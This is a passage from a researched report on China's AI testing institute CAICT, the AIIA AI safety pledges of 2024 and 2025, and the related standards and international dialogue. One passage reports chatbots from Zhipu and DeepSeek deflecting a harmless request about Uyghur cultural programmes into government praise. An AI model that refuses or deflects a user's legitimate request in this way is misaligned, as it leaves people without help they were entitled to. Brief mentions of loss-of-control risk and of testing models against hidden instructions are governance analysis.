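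CAICT is also close to the companies whose models it tests. According to 安全内参, its president, Yu Xiaohui, was also secretary-general of AIIA in July 2025. Alibaba Cloud co-wrote the 2024 security report, and a year later CAICT graded nine Alibaba models. Ant Group, which helped test DeepSeek's model, is an Alibaba affiliate and develops large models itself.

The best evidence that CAICT wasn't only trying to please the industry is that it put 11 of 15 coding models in the two worst grades. But bad grades don't show that it treated every company alike, and a testing body benefits when people believe testing is needed.

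CAICT's findings of problems are therefore more convincing than its good grades. Outsiders could check those grades if CAICT published its limits, a sample of the questions and the names of the models. CAICT conceded in January 2026 that the industry had no agreed methods or measures and that results from different testers were hard to compare.

### Ao Li and the case for insurance

Even an independent test would go out of date. On 20 October 2026, Ao Li, another vice president of CAICT, told the Financial Street Forum, a finance conference in Beijing, that a model's behaviour changes quickly from version to version, so an assessment at one moment can't guarantee its safety over a long period. Ao Li added that AI was moving from wrong statements to wrong actions and had already caused real economic losses. The news outlet The Paper summarised the speech in *中国信通院敖立* (2026).

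Both points make insurance more attractive but harder to price. Ao Li said that general benchmarks and scattered data can't directly support an insurer's calculations. An insurer can't tell from a hallucination rate of 10% how many of those errors will lead to claims, or how large the claims will be.

Ao Li also warned that many companies are coming to rely on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of an AI accident in a year. If the accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and set aside money for them. If all the companies use one model and a single flaw causes every accident, the insurer will have no claims in most years but 1,000 in a bad one, which could ruin it even though the average is the same.

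CAICT had already written in December 2024 that removing all risk was neither technically possible nor worth attempting, and had suggested insurance for risks with large financial losses but little effect on society. Ao Li explained that hallucination and unexplainable decisions are part of how AI works, so protection can reduce the risk to an acceptable level but not to zero. A company will have to bear the remaining risk for as long as it uses the technology, and insurance would let it pay a known cost each year instead of facing a loss it can't predict.

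## December 2024 to 2026: industry commitments, standards and international dialogue

Wei Liang is not known to have had a part in the AI Safety Commitments of December 2024 or the expanded version of July 2025, or to have spoken on commitments, standards or governance at an AIIA or WAIC event. CAICT wrote in January 2026 that it had drafted the pledge and released it through AIIA, so Wei, as a vice president, may well have seen or approved the text. But neither version names an individual author, and Yu Xiaohui, then CAICT's president, led the 2025 launch.

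His colleagues took the public roles in this work. At AIIA's plenary meeting in Beijing on 3 February 2026, Yu set out priorities for the year, Wei Kai presented the annual report and Wu Tongning, from CAICT's AI research institute, hosted the opening. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, doesn't mention Wei Liang in its account of the meeting, *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026). Wei Kai also co-led a survey of AI standards around the world, the World Internet Conference's *全球人工智能标准发展报告* (2025).

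### The six commitments of 2024

AIIA had published a draft pledge in May 2019, which DigiChina translated, with general principles such as fairness, privacy and the ability of people to take over from an AI system. The 2024 pledge is more practical. In AIIA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), companies make six promises:

1. Safety teams: they will name a leader responsible for AI safety, set up specialised teams and manage risks throughout development and use. They will set "realistic" baselines for risk and take suitable precautions with open-source models.
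2. Testing: they will have experts attack a model before they release or update it. For large models, they will give priority to understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law.
3. Data: they will look for poisoned training data and deal with it quickly. They will also encrypt business data, control access to it and stop models from revealing users' private information.
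4. Infrastructure: they will monitor the hardware and software that a model runs on, try to break into their own systems regularly, and have a plan for incidents that settles who does what.
5. Transparency: they will tell the public what a model can do, where it is suitable and what its limits and risks are, for instance in model documentation or service agreements.
6. Research: they will study the risks of new applications, including bias and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, and share their findings.

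The third and fourth promises are close to ordinary information security, which large technology companies have practised for years. The second is new work for many of them, but it doesn't set a standard that models must meet. A company could test a model thoroughly, find that it often gives dangerous medical advice, and still release it without breaking the promise as worded. The baselines in the first promise might prevent this, but each company chooses its own.

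The testing priorities are also mostly about whether a model works well in a hospital or a bank. The second promise doesn't cover abilities that would be dangerous because the model works well, such as skill at hacking or designing pathogens. The sixth comes closer because it mentions agents that people can't control, but in it the companies promise only to do research.

Seventeen companies signed at first, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine, and the start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Ant Group, SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek, 4Paradigm and the security company 360 also signed, as did China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom. Moonshot, another leading start-up, was not on the first list. By January 2026 CAICT counted 22 signatories.

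### What the companies disclosed

CAICT then asked the signatories to send in details by 15 March 2025, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety tests, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter by the Beijing-based consultancy Concordia AI. CAICT wanted to collect good practices for the rest of the industry. It also encouraged companies to share their methods for evaluating risk, and pointed to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the two US developers tie their precautions to how dangerous a model's abilities are.

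CAICT doesn't seem to have published the March reports themselves, but in July 2025, 18 companies disclosed safety measures on a public website that CAICT hosts. CAICT counted 43 "typical practices" there, covering topics such as the structure of safety teams, risk baselines, red-team methods and emergency plans. It is unclear how much of this came from the March reports.

The 43 practices came from 18 companies, an average of fewer than three each, for a pledge with six commitments. If every company contributed at least one practice and each practice belonged to one commitment, at most five companies could have covered all six. CAICT may have picked the 43 from a longer list, so the companies could have done more than these practices show. Still, the disclosures look more like a collection of examples than a full account of whether each company has kept the pledge.

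The topics are useful because a customer who compares two companies' red-team methods may notice that one tests only in Chinese, or only before the first release. But the companies wrote the descriptions themselves, and a company with a weak safety team is unlikely to disclose it.

### The expanded version of 2025

Yu Xiaohui presented the Commitments Framework on 26 July 2025 at a WAIC session in Shanghai, with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Center for Information Industry Development, another institute under MIIT. The text that 安全内参 published repeats the first five commitments of 2024 almost word for word, changes the sixth and adds a seventh.

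Under the new sixth commitment, companies promise to assess the misuse of AI "in frontier fields" and to prevent misuse in high-risk situations. Preventing misuse is a stronger promise than studying it. But the revision dropped the phrase about uncontrollable elements in agents and robots and the references to bias and discrimination. The Framework therefore covers the deliberate misuse of advanced AI better than the 2024 pledge did, but it gives less coverage to the danger that an AI system will escape control.

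In the seventh commitment, on international cooperation, companies promise to join global discussions of AI safety and share what they have learned about finding, assessing and controlling risks. They also promise to educate the public and offer training in AI skills, to narrow the gap between those who have access to AI and those who don't. The text sets no amounts or deadlines, so almost any company could claim to be meeting these promises.

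It isn't clear that any company signed this version. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) described it as a second round of commitments that did not include DeepSeek. But according to the preamble, the members of CnAISDA, a network of Chinese institutions working on AI safety, launched the Framework, and the network's founding members are universities, research institutes and think tanks. The published text has no list of companies, and CAICT's count of 22 signatories refers to the 2024 pledge. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that it had turned away from safety.

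### How the pledge compares with Seoul

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found similar and sometimes identical language in the Seoul and Chinese pledges on red-teaming, transparency and safety organisation, and thought that the Seoul commitments had directly inspired the Chinese text. Singer also noted that the Chinese pledge goes further on data security, infrastructure and open-source models, which matter a lot to companies such as DeepSeek.

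The main difference is that the Seoul signatories promised to set thresholds, which means deciding in advance what level of risk they will not accept and what they will do if a model reaches it. If tests show that a new model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, a company with a threshold for this has already decided to hold the model back until it has safeguards that work. A company that has signed only the Chinese pledge has promised to have a process for handling risks, but it can wait for the test results before deciding how much risk to accept. By then it may have announced a launch date, and its competitors may be about to release their own models.

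Singer suggested an economic reason for leaving thresholds out. The government was counting on AI for growth and wanted to reassure companies after its earlier crackdown on the technology industry, so red lines may have seemed too restrictive. This explanation is plausible, though neither CAICT nor AIIA is known to have given it.

CAICT does not seem to object to thresholds in principle. It had referred signatories to the OpenAI and Anthropic policies, which use them. In its January 2026 report, CAICT advised developers to define how much frontier risk they would accept, citing as an example OpenAI's rule of deploying only models it rates medium risk or lower. According to AI Frontiers, CnAISDA's founding document calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that could pose catastrophic risks. The 2025 Framework includes none of this, although CAICT led the work on it and CnAISDA's members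 launched it.

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments at first, but by early 2025 three had signed. AI Frontiers reported later that year that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy.

### Can a voluntary pledge put pressure on companies?

The Chinese pledge does not bind the companies, and it contains no penalties, inspections or procedure for removing a company that ignores it. In the preamble, the companies invite supervision by "all stakeholders", but members of the public who suspect that a company skipped its tests have no way to see or demand the results. The pledge is also easy to sign, since a company that already has a security department and publishes model documentation can claim to meet much of it on the first day.

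However, Chinese companies may feel more pressure than the pledge's text suggests. Singer argued that MIIT's backing gives the promises particular weight in a country where industry initiatives usually follow government priorities. A company that wants good relations with the ministry has a reason to answer when CAICT asks for a report. Singer also noted that AIIA's recommendations and self-discipline pledge of 2019 and 2020 helped lay the basis for China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If companies expect the newer pledge to become law too, they have a reason to prepare early. But this is only one precedent, and MIIT also wants the industry to grow fast.

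Disclosure can add to this pressure if someone checks it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study of US pledges, concluded that companies should publish how they meet their commitments and that outsiders should be able to verify what they publish. CAICT's website partly meets the first recommendation. On the second, CAICT said in a July 2025 announcement carried by 安全内参 that it would use both disclosure and "test verification" to put the Framework into practice.

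Half a year later, this was still mostly a plan. CAICT wrote in January 2026 that the industry could in future use the pledge, controlled trials and cooperation with third parties to test whether disclosures were true. It cited a pilot in Singapore in which companies from several countries had their AI systems tested under a common framework and the organisers published a report. At the February plenary, Yu called for stronger industry self-discipline and a national testing and validation platform. CAICT is not known to have published any checks of individual companies' disclosures since then.

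Such checks wouldn't be hard to start. If a company discloses that it trains its models to resist hidden instructions, CAICT could run a few thousand attacks from its own benchmark against the released model and compare the result with the claim. Deciding whether to name a company that failed would be harder, since CAICT has kept most of its test results anonymous.

### Whose idea of safety?

The pledge doesn't define a safe answer, which has led to a different objection. *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), from the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics, argued that Western readers were wrong to take the pledge as a sign of shared concerns. Ten of the 17 signatories had contributed to the national standard for generative AI, which puts political content at the top of its list of risks. In China, the red-teaming that companies promise includes making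 sure their models give politically acceptable answers.

China Media Project also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and instead praised the government's efforts to protect minority cultures. Alibaba's model recommended some programmes but also promoted government initiatives. The test was small, but it shows that a "safe" model can be unhelpful to users who have done nothing wrong.

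This is a good reason to ask what a company tested for before accepting its word that a model is safe, but it doesn't make the whole pledge a tool of censorship. The clauses on poisoned data, penetration tests and incident plans would be sensible in any country, and the text doesn't mention political content. The same red team can test for both forbidden opinions and instructions for making a nerve agent, and it is not known how each company divides its time between the two.

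### From the pledge to standards

Standards could make the pledge more precise, and China has two committees working on them. TC260, the cybersecurity committee, writes national standards. MIIT's AI standards committee, set up in December 2024, the same month as the pledge, writes standards for the industries the ministry oversees.

In January 2025 TC260 published a draft plan that mapped 24 existing and future standards. Concordia AI found that several concerned the most advanced models, including planned standards on loss of control, agent safety and alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend). One proposal was a guide to building "guardrails" against loss of control, though it was unclear whether anyone had begun writing it.

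MIIT's committee followed in March 2025 with a draft guide to its own standards, which it planned to complete within two to three years. It released the 2025 edition of the guide that July. The draft covered infrastructure, data, models and applications, many of the same areas as the pledge. It also included standards for classifying risks and explaining how models reach their decisions.

CAICT is helping to turn such promises into standards. It leads a project for an industry standard on how well an organisation manages AI risks, which, according to CAICT, will set out requirements for teams, procedures and risk control. These requirements are similar to the first commitment, which a company can now satisfy by naming a safety leader and writing down a process. Under a detailed standard, an assessor could check whether the leader has the authority to stop a release, or when the team last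 updated its list of risks. A bank could then require its AI suppliers to meet the standard, which would give a voluntary promise commercial consequences. The final text may not be demanding enough for this, since companies usually help to write the standards that apply to them.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) is a broader guide than the individual standards. It set out principles for AI governance and safety guidelines mainly for the private sector. Version 3.0 came out during China's Cybersecurity Week in September 2026. Economic Daily (2026) reported in *以安全治理护航人工智能产业创新* that the new version kept the approach of classifying risks, matching them with technical measures and adding wider governance.

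About two weeks before that event, Wang Lihong, an official at the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had listed five main risks of AI at a press conference. TMTPost's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) summarised them: flaws in the technology that developers can't fully remove, leaps in ability that bring an extreme risk of losing control, fast-changing applications, misuse, and the dominance of some countries over AI technology. The second shows that a Chinese regulator was by then openly discussing loss of control, which the 2025 Framework had left out of its clause on frontier risks. The last is more a complaint about international politics than a safety problem.

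### CAICT's part in CnAISDA

CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Eight institutions, including Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, founded it and launched it in February 2025, around the time of the AI summit in Paris. Its Chinese name means "network", which describes it better because the members keep their own staff and work.

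Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), who also wrote the AI Frontiers commentary, concluded in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the institute's main job was to represent China in international discussions. Unlike the British and US institutes, it didn't test models itself. The paper also found that the institute had no dedicated staff or budget, and that its exact relationship with the government was unclear.

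CAICT is valuable to the network because it has testers. A foreign safety institute comparing methods for measuring hallucination, for example, can learn more from CAICT than from an association without a laboratory. But Singer and colleagues cautioned that the quality of the members' evaluations was sometimes unclear, and that the tests ranged from whether a model produced outputs that might damage China's image to whether it helped with dangerous chemicals. A foreign partner would need to know what a given result measured.

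Tsinghua is at the centre of the network, whose website listed Wei Kai as the CAICT expert among its leaders in 2025, according to AI Frontiers. Wei Liang is not known to hold a position in it.

### WAIC in 2025 and 2026

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI who have warned about its dangers, attended CnAISDA's session at WAIC 2025, where Yu presented the Commitments Framework. In an account republished by 安全内参, CAICT reported that foreign participants highly praised the Chinese companies' commitments, but it quoted none of those participants. The account is therefore better evidence of how CAICT wanted the pledge to be seen abroad than of what foreign experts thought.

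CAICT also unveiled an Open-Source Safety Initiative for Large Models around the time of the conference. City News Service's *Open-source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025) reported that its partners included UNIDO, the British Standards Institution and Ant Group. Open-source models need separate attention because a developer that finds a flaw after release can't make everyone who downloaded the model install a fix. Open-source safety is also one of the few points on which the Chinese pledge is more explicit than the Seoul one.

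At WAIC 2026, CnAISDA held a closed-door meeting on 18 July about testing advanced models, recognising each other's safety standards and protecting critical infrastructure. More than 70 people took part, including delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner, named misuse, loss of control over long tasks and "cognitive erosion" as three main risks. He argued that trust would have to come from open methods, shared standards and tests that others can repeat.

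CAICT's tests, whose questions and grading limits are largely unpublished, don't yet meet that last condition. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, lists CAICT as a founder of the network but not as a host of the meeting. The speakers it names came from Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

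### Wei Liang's BRICS panel

Wei Liang's own known appearance in international discussions of AI during this period was on a different subject. On 17 September 2025 he spoke on a 40-minute online panel called "Scaling BRICS Industrial Competencies". According to UNIDO, the panel covered how the BRICS countries could speed up the adoption of AI in industry through shared solutions, training and centres of excellence.

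The panel fits his background in networks and the industrial internet much better than one on red-teaming would have. Its topic overlaps with the seventh commitment of the 2025 Framework, under which companies promise to offer training and help narrow the gap in access to AI. UNIDO had also partnered with CAICT on the open-source safety initiative two months earlier. But UNIDO doesn't mention safety, testing or the pledge in its description of the panel, and there is no known transcript of Wei Liang's remarks.
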